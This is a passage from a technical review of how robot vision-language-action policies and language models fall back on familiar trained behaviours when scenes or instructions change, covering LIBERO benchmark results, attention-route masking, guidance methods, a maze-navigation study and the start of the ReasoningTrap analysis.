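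Arms can also respond to a changed position after they have started moving. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested ten robot policies with physical changes such as a moved target or a new obstacle. A change lowered success by about the same amount whether it came mid-motion or before the arm started, with a difference of 0.6 points and an interval that included zero. That difference combines the benefit of progress already made with the disadvantage of having less time left, so it doesn't isolate steering. But the tests showed no sign that arms were generally worse at coping with such changes once they were moving.

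### When the arm settles on a task

All five splices came from the Long suite, whose tasks have several stages. In one, the arm completed a segment from one trained task and then began a segment from another, although the instruction specified a different pair of objects. The switch came between stages, so it could reflect a new choice at the start of the second stage rather than competition between two goals throughout the first.

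The other three suites produced no splices in 309 rollouts. If those rollouts were independent and annotators never missed a splice, the true rate would probably be below about 1%. Neither assumption holds exactly, because the researchers repeated the same tests several times and an annotator could miss a short detour.

The choice of tests matters even more here. Four of the five splices came from the 12 rollouts in which Chen and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with one from a different task. The other 369 rollouts produced only one. In those 12 rollouts, the scene suggested one practiced task and the instruction another, which is where competition seems most likely. A study with more tests of this kind might have found many splices.

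Even a complete replay doesn't show when the arm's choice of task became fixed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, tested this by changing the instruction partway through. They used two LIBERO tasks with the same layout and two identical bowls, one on a stove and one on a cabinet. $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ followed the new instruction in 80 of 80 trials when it came at step 0, but in only 2 of 80 at step 15. The gripper typically closed on a bowl between steps 37 and 51, so the choice of bowl was effectively fixed well before the arm touched it.

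Li and colleagues explain this with an argument much like Lian and colleagues' bound, applied within an episode. At step 0 the two scenes look identical, and only the instruction identifies the task. By step 10, a simple classifier could identify the task from the policy's image features with at least 96% accuracy, because the arm was already heading for one of the bowls. From then on, a policy can fit the demonstrations without using the instruction.

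This also explains how a small early bias toward one goal could decide an episode. If the arm moves slightly toward the old bowl, the new view resembles demonstrations of reaching for that bowl, and the policy keeps reaching for it. Two goals might therefore compete during the first few steps, yet the path could still look like a replay from beginning to end.

$\pi_{0.5}$ seems to settle on an object as it approaches one, and on a destination once it carries the object there. On LIBERO Goal, when only the destination changed, the policy followed every change up to step 40 and 14 of 16 at step 60. It no longer did so reliably at step 80, when the arm was already carrying the bowl toward the old destination. This pattern fits the splices between stages.

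To see whether the new instruction still had some influence after the arm had settled, Li and colleagues compared two changes in movement. Let $d^\star$ be the change needed to redirect the arm to the new task, and $\Delta$ the change that the new instruction produces in the policy's predicted movement. The share of the needed change that the policy makes is

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta \cdot d^\star}{\lVert d^\star \rVert^2}.$$

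If the arm needs to move 10 mm farther to the right and the new instruction moves it 4 mm farther, then $\rho = 0.4$. For $\pi_{0.5}$, $\rho$ fell from 0.93 at the start to 0.01 at step 20, then recovered to 0.45 by step 60. For $\pi_0$, it fell from 0.89 to 0.41 and stayed between 0.36 and 0.49 as the arm approached and grasped the bowl. So $\pi_{0.5}$ was close to having a single active goal for a time, whereas in $\pi_0$ the new instruction kept affecting the arm's motion, but too weakly to determine where the arm went.

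Interrupted arms did not always return to their first task. When Li and colleagues named a different object at step 20 of a Goal episode, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the new task in 12 of 48 trials, the old one in 1, and neither in 35. They call these 35 cases freezing, which includes stalling and turning too late. *DeRail* also shows arms that drift partway toward another task's path after the instruction changes, sometimes toward a task that neither instruction named.

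Early choice therefore describes Chen and colleagues' undisturbed episodes better than interrupted ones. An interruption creates a conflict that their tests did not, because the arm has already moved under a different command. But an arm may also stall between two bowls because no demonstration covers that position, rather than because of a conflict.

### Replacing the internal state

If a policy selects a familiar task, that selection should appear in the information sent to the part of the policy that generates movements. Chen and colleagues looked for it in the keys and values, which are arrays that $\pi_{0.5}$ computes from the image and instruction and passes to that part.

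The researchers took 45 Goal rollouts in which the arm had done another trained task. Using the same image throughout, they computed the arrays for the changed instruction and for each of the ten training instructions. In 34 cases, the closest match was the task the arm had done, and in 43 that task was among the closest three. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified the task in 22 cases. The arrays for the changed instruction predicted the wrong task better than its wording did, which makes a single fallback task a less likely explanation for most of the switches. The result also supports early selection, because the comparison did not use the path that followed.

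To test for a causal effect, they replaced the arrays during Object episodes. Every time the policy planned its next movements, it received arrays computed from the first image and instruction of a different task. The real scene and instruction stayed the same. The arm finished closer to the other task's object than to its own in 109 of 200 rollouts. In 200 control rollouts with the original task's arrays, it never did. A similar replacement in GR00T N1.7 redirected the arm in 121 of 200 rollouts.

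The arm finished closer to the other object in 109 of 200 rollouts, but these were unevenly spread across the 50 pairs of tasks. With four rollouts per pair, the arm finished closer to the other object in all four for 25 pairs and in none for 21. In every pair, though, the replacement moved the arm more toward the other object than the control did.

None of the 200 redirected arms completed the other task. The substituted arrays came from the start of an episode and never changed, so that part of the network no longer carried the arm's current view. The arm could head in roughly the right direction but had little information for the final approach. Grant and colleagues' recordings led to a similar failure, in which arms went to a recorded position and grasped nothing. The experiments show that internal states can select where an arm goes, but steering it accurately requires current information.

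Chen and colleagues replaced the arrays at every planning step, so their experiment can't show when selection normally happens. A better test would replace them only at the beginning and then restore the real ones. If the arm continued toward the other object, the early choice would have been enough to determine where it went, but if it turned back, the instruction and current images must still have influenced it.

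Li and colleagues did something comparable by moving the arm itself. After changing the instruction, they moved the gripper to a position from which the arm had approached the new object in successful runs, then let the policy continue. Success rose from 1.2% to 93.1% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 0% to 93.1% for $\pi_0$. The policies could do the new task under the new instruction, but they needed to start from a place where they could follow the familiar path for that task.

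### Training the same instruction with different movements

Chen and colleagues trace the replays to demonstrations in which each instruction is paired with a narrow set of paths. A policy can fit these demonstrations by learning one path per instruction, without learning how the path should depend on the scene. Even with four times as much of the same data, success on the changed tasks remained at least 34 percentage points below success on the unchanged ones.

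Their remedy, equivariant counterfactual training (ECT), adds scenes in which the same instruction requires a different movement. In simulation, they mirror or shift a scene and transform the demonstrated path to match. A controller then replays the new path, and they keep only the successful replays. They train on each original demonstration and its counterpart in the same update.

The policy's input images must also distinguish scenes that require different movements. Mirroring Object scenes from front to back changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on ordinary Object tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or adding a shift, avoided the problem.

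The researchers then repeated the 381 tests and labeled the new rollouts the same way. Each cell gives the percentage before and after ECT.

| Suite | Followed the change | Familiar path or splice | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 42.5 → 64.2 | 51.7 → 31.7 | 5.8 → 4.2 |
| Object | 40.6 → 75.4 | 58.0 → 24.6 | 1.4 → 0.0 |
| Goal | 12.5 → 26.7 | 82.5 → 60.8 | 5.0 → 12.5 |
| Long | 9.7 → 27.8 | 87.5 → 72.2 | 2.8 → 0.0 |
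| All | 26.5 → 47.5 | 69.3 → 47.2 | 4.2 → 5.2 |

Familiar paths became less common in every suite, but ECT may not explain the whole drop, because the original policy's entire network was fine-tuned while the ECT policy's language part stayed frozen. When the training method, number of steps and batch size were matched, average success after swapped positions was still higher with ECT, at 59% compared with 36%. On a real arm, with 400 demonstrations per policy, success at new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40.

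The gains depended on what the added scenes varied. When an instruction in the Spatial suite named a new destination, the arm completed the old placement in 3 of 30 rollouts, down from 29. When the instruction named a new object, the arm still picked up the usual bowl. Every Spatial instruction in training named that bowl, so the policy had never needed to use the object's name in that suite.

The paths changed less than the completion rates. In 10 of the 30 rollouts with a new destination, the closest demonstration still came from the source task, but the arm completed that task in only 3 of the 30. In at least seven rollouts, then, the arm followed a path most like the source task's without finishing that task. In some of these, it may have started toward the old destination and turned back. But both tasks include picking up the bowl, and no Spatial demonstration goes to the new destination,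 so a correct path could also be closest to a source-task demonstration. Checking where each path leaves the old route would distinguish these cases.

### Commands that never reached the policy

An arm can appear to follow a default because it never received the new command. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) introduced a benchmark that changes LIBERO's scenes and instructions, and the released evaluation code had this problem. For two kinds of test, the benchmark writes the new instruction into a task file but leaves the file's name unchanged, and the code read the instruction from the name. In tests that changed the task, the policy therefore received the old instruction while the simulator checked for the new goal. An arm that followed instructions perfectly would fail every such test and appear to have a very strong default.

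Chen and colleagues corrected the error before running their tests. They also gave the instructions the policy received to a simple program that knew the exact object positions. The program completed 90 of 100 changed Object tasks, while $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 11%. The instructions were reaching the system and most of the tasks were possible, so the low score reflects the policy's own failures.

Correcting the instructions considerably changes the measured size of a default. *RageVLA* cites a separate evaluation in which $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on changed tasks averaged 4% with instructions from the file names and 26% with the correct ones. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists 1%, but it is unclear which instructions produced its entries. *LIBERO-PRO* itself describes policies whose outputs stay the same when the instructions are corrupted, but this finding is hard to interpret without knowing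 exactly what text the policies received.

An apparent weakness in a robot policy's vision or movement can be a reaction to a garbled instruction. *La-JEPA* (2026) found that the evaluation code for the LIBERO-Plus benchmark added stray settings to the instructions in 8,493 of 10,030 test cases. One instruction to put soup in a basket ended with "view 0 0 100 2 4 initstate 0". Removing the extra text raised FastWAM's score by 19.3 points, while the scores of several other policies changed by at most 1.4.

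Some paths are evidence that the arm received a new command. In 21 of 30 Goal rollouts with several changed words, the arm did a different trained task, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had received only the old instruction. All 30 Spatial rollouts with a new destination followed the source task, as they would have if the instruction had never changed, so their paths do not show whether the new command arrived. A delivery error is unlikely there, however, because the same instructions led the ECT policy to abandon the old placement in 27 of 30 rollouts.

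## Robot arms drawn back to where an object used to be

When researchers removed the salad dressing from a simulated LIBERO scene and asked a robot policy to pick it up, the arm went to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. *LIBERO-PRO* calls this "grasping the air". When they put alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the arm grasped the soup. When they moved an object slightly, the arm headed for the old spot. *LIBERO-PRO* attributes these failures to memorization. Its successor, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), lists similar failures but warns that they do not by themselves show that memorization is the cause.

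The warning is fair, because an arm that closes on an empty spot may be repeating a fixed movement, doing the scene's usual task, or moving to a place it learned to link with the words "salad dressing". The bottle was also gone, so there was no correct place for the arm to go.

The benchmark's position tests avoid that last problem because they move objects but keep the same instruction. The error that delivered outdated instructions in some of its other tests therefore doesn't affect them. The success rates of OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ fell to zero when objects were moved more than 0.2 units, while $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4. On the Goal suite, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 38% of episodes with moved objects and the other two in none.

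However, a failure rate doesn't show where the arm went. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports that in position tests on the Spatial suite, a policy called SmolVLA grasped the requested bowl first in 88.8% of episodes but completed none of the tasks.

### Recording the first grasp

That study therefore records the location of the first grasp. The researchers find the first step where the policy's gripper command changes from open to closed, and attribute the grasp to the nearest object. If that object is the requested one, the episode counts as a reach. The attribution is rarely in doubt, because over some 30,000 reaches the gripper was typically about 2 cm from the object's center, and it was more than 15 cm away in only 0.2%.

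The first grasp records part of the order of events, which Fang and colleagues' contact rates do not. If the arm grasps the bowl at the old place and then turns to the right object, the episode does not count as a reach, though it may still count as a success. But the measure leaves out everything before the gripper closes, so an arm that heads for the old place, swerves and grasps the moved object gets the same score as one that goes straight to that object.

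### Telling a scene shortcut from an instruction shortcut

The researchers compared six VLAs on five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite. In the suite's demonstrations, the requested object is always at one of two fixed places. An object's habitual goal location is the place it occupied in the demonstrations that requested it.

In the first test, the requested object switched places with another object, and the instruction stayed the same. Five of the policies closed the gripper at the requested object's usual location in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. $\pi_{0.5}$ closed it at the usual location in 121 of 200 episodes and on the moved object in 42.

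This test can't distinguish between the two shortcuts. If the butter is now where the soup used to be, an arm may go there because the correct grasp in this scene was always there, or because it associates the word "soup" with that place. Chen and colleagues' test with swapped objects has the same ambiguity.

The second test keeps the scene and changes the instruction. Suppose the scene comes from the soup task, but the instruction now names the cream cheese. In the demonstrations of the cream cheese task, the cream cheese was at the suite's other fixed place, but in this scene it is somewhere else. An arm using a scene shortcut goes to the soup, one using an instruction shortcut goes to whatever is now in the cream cheese's usual place, and one that looks for the cream cheese goes to where it is now. The researchers chose five combinations of scene and instruction in which all three places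 differ.

| Policy | Episodes | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's habitual location | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 83.5% | 15% | 0% | 1.5% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 200 | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% | 3% |
| $\pi_0$ | 200 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 200 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% | 2.5% |

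The first three policies mostly took the scene shortcut, and the last three mostly took the instruction shortcut. All six would score near zero on success rate, but OpenVLA-OFT behaved as if the request had not changed, while $\pi_0$ changed its destination almost every time and still went to the wrong object.

### Two results for the same policy

These figures seem to contradict the results of Jiang and colleagues, who also changed the requested object in Object scenes. Their $\pi_{0.5}$ approached the original target in 86.5% of trials and the new target in 13.0%, which looks like a scene shortcut.

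The studies agree that the arm rarely goes to the requested object, but they disagree about where it goes instead. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* ran LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks on all ten Object scenes and found that $\pi_{0.5}$ grasped the requested object first in 13.0% of episodes. Most of those episodes came from a single scene, where the arm grasped the requested soup every time. $\pi_0$ also grasped the soup every time in that scene but never reached the requested object in the other nine, so the soup was probably at its usual location.

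Both studies phrased the new request as a training instruction, so wording doesn't explain the difference, but the choice of scenes partly does. In each of the ten scenes, Jiang and colleagues replaced the target with each of the five other objects, for 50 combinations. The distances reported in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* sort the ten objects into two groups of five, one for each habitual location. In 20 of the 50 combinations, the old and new targets belong to the same group, so both shortcuts lead to the original target. One of these is the example Jiang and colleagues illustrate, in which the arm keeps grasping the tomato sauce after a request for the BBQ sauce.

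The other 30 combinations should still have revealed an instruction shortcut. Only one object per scene can be at the second fixed place, so the requested object was at its own habitual location in at most 10 of them. In the remaining 20 or more (at least 40% of the total), an arm using an instruction shortcut should have gone to neither target. If the arm had split its choices as in the table above, it would have gone to the original target in about half of all trials, rather than the observed 86.5%.

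The scoring also differs, but that can't fully explain the gap. Jiang and colleagues counted any committed approach, not only the first, so an arm could have grasped a third object before turning to the original target. This is unlikely as a general explanation, because the simulator's checks recorded the arm completing the original task in 69.5% of trials and the new one in 11.5%. That leaves at most 19% in which it delivered neither target.

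The most plausible remaining explanation is that the two teams tested different versions of $\pi_{0.5}$, or ran the same version with different settings. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* used the released LIBERO checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained network. Jiang and colleagues used public checkpoints where available and trained their own otherwise, but do not identify their $\pi_{0.5}$ checkpoint. If the checkpoint is the cause, fine-tuning the same architecture on the same demonstrations can produce either default.

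Other results for $\pi_{0.5}$ are mixed. In Xie and Alanwar's swapped Object episodes, it did neither the requested task nor the usual one 42% of the time, as expected if the arm often delivers a third object. In Fang and colleagues' Object scenes, it touched the trained object in 68.8% of episodes, which is closer to Jiang and colleagues' result. Recording the first grasp for both checkpoints on the 30 combinations where the targets have different habitual locations would show whether the policies differ.

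### Masking one route at a time

When an arm returns to an object's old location, the network may have failed to locate the moved object, or it may have located it and sent the arm to the old place anyway. Attention, the operation by which a network's tokens (its units of text, image or movement) read information from one another, can help distinguish these cases. After a wine bottle was moved, the share of attention from the words "wine bottle" to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30% in $\pi_{0.5}$, but attention did not follow the bottle in $\pi_0$ or $\pi_0$-FAST. So $\pi_{0.5}$ appears to locate objects that its arm then doesn't go to, although attention to a place doesn't prove that the network uses the information.

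To test this, the researchers separated two routes by which an instruction can affect movement. On the image route, image tokens attend to the instruction, and the tokens that produce movement then attend to the image tokens. On the direct route, the movement tokens attend to the instruction. The researchers masked a route by setting the attention on one of its links to zero throughout the network, leaving the other route open and the camera images and instruction unchanged.

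They confirmed that each mask worked. With the image route masked, scrambling the instruction's word order did not change the image tokens. With the direct route masked, overwriting the instruction's stored values left the predicted movement unchanged.

The main test used 200 episodes with a swapped object. In two of the five tasks, the swap put the requested object at the other fixed place, where a grasp might come from memory rather than sight. The researchers did not count those grasps as reaches, which gives the unmodified policy 29 reaches instead of 43.

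| Route masked | First grasp on moved object | At its habitual location | Other or not counted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 52 | 15 |
| Image | 0 | 112 | 88 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 75 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 110 | 8 |

Masking the image route eliminated all 29 reaches, so the policy was using what it saw of the moved object. Masking the direct route raised reaches to 64 and cut grasps at the habitual location by almost half, so that route had been harmful. With both routes masked, only 4 reaches remained, so the gain from masking the direct route depended on the image route. Completions exceed reaches in the third row because the simulator also credits tasks that began with one of the uncounted grasps. A repeat with 250 episodes gave 35 reaches with no mask, 0 with the image route masked and 71 with the direct route masked.

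In the original scenes, the policy with its direct route masked still grasped the right object first in 199 of 200 episodes and completed the task in 196. The direct route is therefore almost unnecessary when the object is in its usual place. Sight and memory then lead to the same spot, so training does little to favor one over the other.

The masking results are stronger evidence of competition than any path alone. A grasp at the old location could come from a fixed movement, a failure to detect the object, or a conflict in which the old location had the stronger influence. Even a path that heads for the old location and then turns around could come from an agent that had one goal at a time. Each mask removes one influence while the scene, instruction, starting state and random noise stay the same, and the masks change the destination in opposite directions. Damage to the network could explain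 the lost reaches, but it doesn't easily explain why the arm does better with less information. Masking the image route also didn't simply disable the arm, which still grasped the right object first in 213 of 250 episodes in the original scenes.

By contrast, with its direct route masked, $\pi_0$ still closed its gripper at the habitual location in 198 of 200 episodes, compared with 197 without the mask, and never on the moved object. Suppressing a default reveals a competing goal only if the policy has one, and these results give no evidence that $\pi_0$ does.

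A further experiment tested what information the direct route carries. In episodes with a moved soup can, the researchers let the movement tokens of $\pi_{0.5}$ read a different object's instruction while the image tokens kept the right one. Grasps at the soup's habitual location fell from 29 to 9 of 50, and reaches rose from 21 to 41. In episodes with moved orange juice, giving the direct route a second object's instruction sent 16 of 50 first grasps to that object's habitual location, where none had gone before. The route seems to carry a remembered place. The effect varies by object, though, since the orange juice's own instruction drew no grasps to that location.

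In $\pi_{0.5}$ the instruction tokens also read the image, so the direct route can carry both memory and information about where things are now. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) found evidence of this by copying activations from a run with one target into a run with another. In the early and middle layers, the target's name determined which object the arm chose. In the later layers, the image and text tokens of $\pi_{0.5}$ both carried the location the arm reached for. Masking the direct route may therefore remove some useful information about the current scene along with the memory.

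The default isn't stored in the object's name alone. Reaches stayed at 30 when the researchers masked only the name on the direct route, but fell to 0 when they masked only the name on the image route. Instruction tokens also attend to each other, so the remembered place may have spread from the name to the rest of the instruction.

### Distance and late corrections

Whether the arm finds an object depends heavily on how far the object has moved. The researchers moved the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle in LIBERO's Goal scene to six new positions each and left their old places empty. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the arm grasped the requested object first.

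| Policy | Under 20 cm | 20–30 cm | Over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| $\pi_0$ | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 100% | 55% | 24% |

Distance only partly explains whether $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the object. It reached the bowl in 2 of 10 episodes at 22.5 cm but in all 10 at 23.7 cm and 26.5 cm in other directions. Beyond 30 cm, it reached the object in 24% of episodes, all at four of the ten positions. In a larger set of Object scenes, success fell more steeply with distance, from 179 of 200 episodes under 20 cm to 16 of 143 at 20 to 30 cm and 0 of 246 beyond that.

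The researchers suggest that visual feedback near the gripper refines a movement without redirecting it. In their measurements, attention from the object's name stayed on the object at any distance, but attention from the movement tokens weakened as the gripper got farther away, especially through the wrist camera. An arm that has gone to the old place can therefore adjust to an object nearby, but a distant one has little influence. This would also explain why $\pi_0$ reaches some objects that have moved only a short way, even though its attention from the object's name does not follow moved objects. The evidence is correlational, since nobody changed the movement tokens' attention to test whether this changed the arm's range.

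If the account is right, late corrections should be common when the new location is close to the old one and rare when it is far away. Many of these corrections would happen before the first grasp, so they would not be counted. The perfect score at distances under 20 cm may therefore include arms that headed for the old location and changed course when they got there, which only the full path could show.

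Some corrections after a wrong first grasp do leave a trace, because an episode can succeed without a reach. Their share has a lower bound:

$$P(\text{success without reach}) \ge P(\text{success}) - P(\text{reach}).$$

With the bowl moved 22.5 cm, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 5 of 10 episodes, but its gripper first closed at the bowl in only 2. In at least 3 episodes, therefore, the gripper first closed somewhere else and the arm still finished the task. That first closure may have been at the bowl's old position or too early on the way to the new one. At the ten positions beyond 30 cm, successes never outnumbered first closures at the bowl, so there is no sign of recovery from a wrong first grasp at those distances.

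Whether a correction works may also depend on what has gone wrong. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) converted a person's comment, such as "down, more, 0.0–0.5 s", into a brief push added to the movements of $\pi_{0.5}$. After the push, the policy continued by itself. This rescued 33 of 328 failed runs on unfamiliar tasks. The pushes were meant for arms that had the right target but moved too far or not far enough. They argue that such a push cannot supply a missing target, but they didn't test this on arms heading for the wrong object.

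Moving things after the arm has started tests late correction more directly, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes such changes. The LingBot-VA policy succeeded 56.7% of the time when the object's destination moved before the episode, but only 29.2% of the time when it moved during the episode. Some of the failing arms may have turned too late and others not at all.

### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

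The masks also provide a way to steer the arm. $\pi_{0.5}$ generates a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps, each along a predicted direction $v$. At every step, the researchers compute $v$ three times: normally, with the image route masked, and with the direct route masked. The differences estimate what each route contributes:

$$v_g = v - v_{\text{image masked}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{direct masked}}.$$

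They then replace $v$ with

$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d,$$

where $a = 5$ amplifies the image route and $b = 1$ subtracts the direct route's whole contribution. For this purpose they mask only the nouns on the image route, and only for the main camera. They call the method Pathway-Separated Guidance. It requires no retraining and no information about where the object is.

Suppose the object's old place is to the left, the object is now to the right, and the policy predicts a movement of 4 mm to the left. With the image route masked, it predicts 6 mm to the left, so $v_g$ is 2 mm to the right. With the direct route masked, it predicts 1 mm to the right, so $v_d$ is 5 mm to the left. The guided movement is $-4 + 5(2) - (-5) = 11$, or 11 mm to the right.

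Fang and colleagues' guidance, which amplifies the effect of the whole instruction, can do the opposite. If the two contributions add up, the policy would move 1 mm to the left without any instruction, and the whole instruction would add 3 mm to the left. Amplifying the instruction's effect by 1.5 gives 5.5 mm to the left, farther toward the old place than the original 4 mm. Something like this happened with the alphabet soup, where whole-instruction guidance cut reaches from 21 to 5 of 50 and most first grasps landed on the butter at the soup's usual location. With the orange juice, the same guidance raised reaches from 28% to 94%, so the instruction's overall effect can also favor the moved object.

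In LIBERO-PRO's position tests on the Object suite, separating the routes raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s reach rate from 22.0% without guidance to 52.6%, and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. From the same 500 starting states, the guided arm gained 153 reaches and lost none. Success on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers had chosen $a$ and $b$ partly using episodes from the test, but reaches still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% in episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with those.

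For most of the ten objects tested, $v_g$ pointed toward the object's new position as the arm moved, before the first grasp. The image route was therefore still pushing the arm toward the object during the movement, as one would expect if both routes contribute to each prediction. The masking results alone would also fit a policy in which one route takes over at the start of each episode. The researchers don't report the direction of $v_d$ along the path, so it's unclear whether the opposing pull lasts as long.

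For objects in the Goal scene more than 30 cm from their old places, guidance raised the rate at which the arm reached the object from 24% to 50%. Replacing $v_g$ with a constant push toward the object's true position raised this rate to 81%, but success was only 18%. A push can redirect an arm over a long distance if something else supplies the target, but reaching the object is not enough to finish the task. Guidance also seems to allow late corrections over longer distances. With the bowl moved 42.8 cm, the guided arm reached it first in 3 of 10 episodes and succeeded in 8, so in at least 5 it recovered after first grasping somewhere else.

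The method depends on the policy being able to find the object. On $\pi_0$, it produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes and no successes. It also failed for some objects with $\pi_{0.5}$. In the position tests, the unmodified policy never grasped the chocolate pudding or the BBQ sauce first in 50 episodes each. Both objects had moved about 22 cm. Guidance raised reaches to 24 of 50 for the pudding but left them at 0 for the BBQ sauce.

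The model's attention may explain the difference. The words "chocolate pudding" drew more attention to the pudding than any other object's name did, whereas the words "BBQ sauce" drew less attention to the sauce than some other name did. The sauce's $v_g$ also had no reliable direction, so guidance had little to amplify. This suggests that the instruction's pull toward the pudding was present but outweighed, while its pull toward the sauce was weak to begin with. When the researchers moved the sauce only 12 cm, however, $\pi_{0.5}$ grasped it first in half the episodes without guidance and in all of them with guidance.

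## Language models drawn to a needless key and to a familiar problem

Researchers who test a robot arm can look up where the soup can was in its training demonstrations. A general-purpose language model learns from so much text that it can have defaults no experimenter gave it, and researchers must partly guess where those came from. Its path can be the moves it makes in a simulated world or the reasoning it writes before answering.

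### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, navigates small mazes drawn in text. Before each move, the model receives the current grid, with letters marking the agent, the goal, and any key or door. It reasons briefly, then chooses up, down, left or right. The prompt tells it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

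When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal, meaning that they followed a shortest route from its current position. But it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key.

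The last two figures both need a baseline. Picking up the key adds no steps if it lies on a shortest route, and Arghal and colleagues don't report how often it did. They also give no chance level for the 75%, and that level can be high. In an open room of 5×5 squares with the goal in the top-right corner, moves up and right are optimal, so the stray moves are those to the left and down, ignoring bumps into walls and moves from the squares that hold the goal and the key. With the key in the top-left corner, the room allows 19 stray moves to the left, all toward the key, and 18 downward, all away from it. An agent that chose among these moves at random, with equal probability, would move toward the key in 19 of 37 cases, or 51%. Other positions give very different results.

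| Position of the key | Stray moves toward the key | All stray moves | Share by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just left of the goal | 4 | 36 | 11% |
| Center of the room | 18 | 36 | 50% |
| Top-left corner | 19 | 37 | 51% |
| Bottom-left corner | 38 | 38 | 100% |

A rate of 75% would be strong evidence of attraction if the key were beside the goal, but no evidence if it were in the opposite corner. Walls matter too, because the only stray move in a corridor is backward. A proper baseline would use the actual mazes and the squares the agent visited.

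The 75% is also based on few moves. If runs averaged ten moves, the agent made only about 28 stray moves per 100 runs, 21 of them toward the key. A single trip to the key could include four of those, so a few runs could account for much of the result.

### Two routes of equal length

Another test gave the agent two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed through the key. Arghal and colleagues ran 100 pairs of trials. The two grids in each pair were identical, except that only one had the key.

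| Measure | With key | Without key |
|---|---|---|
| Picked up the key | 67.3% | not applicable |
| Reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Optimal moves | 76.0% | 74.3% |

If the agent would otherwise have chosen each route half the time, 67.3% is a clear preference, since the sampling error for 100 runs is about 5 points. However, the study doesn't report how often the agent took the same route in the control grid, which is the most important comparison. In separate tests, reflecting or rotating grids made no significant difference to success or accuracy. That makes a strong bias toward one side less likely, but those tests didn't measure choices between equal routes.

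The study also compares the squares visited in the two runs of each pair. On average, the squares common to both runs made up 65.6% of all the squares visited in either, which Arghal and colleagues interpret as a substantial effect of the key. But suppose that the agent takes the key route with probability $p$ when the key is there and splits evenly when it isn't. The two runs then take the same route with probability

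$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

however strongly the key attracts it. To interpret the overlap, one would need to know how much two runs without a key overlap.

The lower success rate with the key is also well within sampling error. The key route is as short as the other one, so taking it isn't a detour. The test can reveal a preference when following it doesn't lengthen the route, but only the doorless mazes can show whether the agent will take a longer route to follow it.

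### Where the pull of the key might come from

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from its general training that keys mean progress in games, and that it doesn't always suppress this association in favor of the stated goal. They didn't train the model to fetch keys, so they can't compare it with an otherwise identical model that lacks the habit.

The pull toward the key may also come from the prompt. It explains how keys and doors work, stresses that the agent must have the key before it can open a door, and gives an example with a locked door. It includes all this even when the maze has no door. An agent that fetches the key may therefore be applying an instruction too broadly instead of following a learned default. Two changes to the prompt would help to separate these explanations. Calling the object a "stone" but keeping the rules should weaken the pull if it comes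 from games, and removing the rules but keeping the word "key" should weaken it if it comes from the prompt.

Some stray moves may have nothing to do with the key. In mazes without keys, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one, so the agent may often have misjudged where things were. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about half of all moves in an open grid lead toward any given square, so even an inaccurate reconstruction would make many wrong moves look right.

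### Familiar problems with a changed condition

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar pull in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out many steps before answering. Their test set, ReasoningTrap, contains 164 problems that resemble well-known ones but have a changed condition and a different solution. Of these, 84 come from competition mathematics and 80 are variants of ten classic puzzles. One puzzle asks how to measure 3 gallons with jugs of 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons, and the answer is to fill the 3-gallon jug. Another uses Fibonacci's rabbits, whose numbers normally grow every month, but makes the first pair permanently infertile. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and calculated the usual growth.

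In these tests, the commanded goal is to solve the problem as written, and the default is the familiar solution. To measure how far the reasoning follows the default, Jang and colleagues split it into $p$ paragraphs and convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They do the same for the familiar solution and the correct one. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the familiar solution:

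$$S = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbb{1}\left[\cos(r_i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \cos(r_i, r_{\text{mod}})\right],$$

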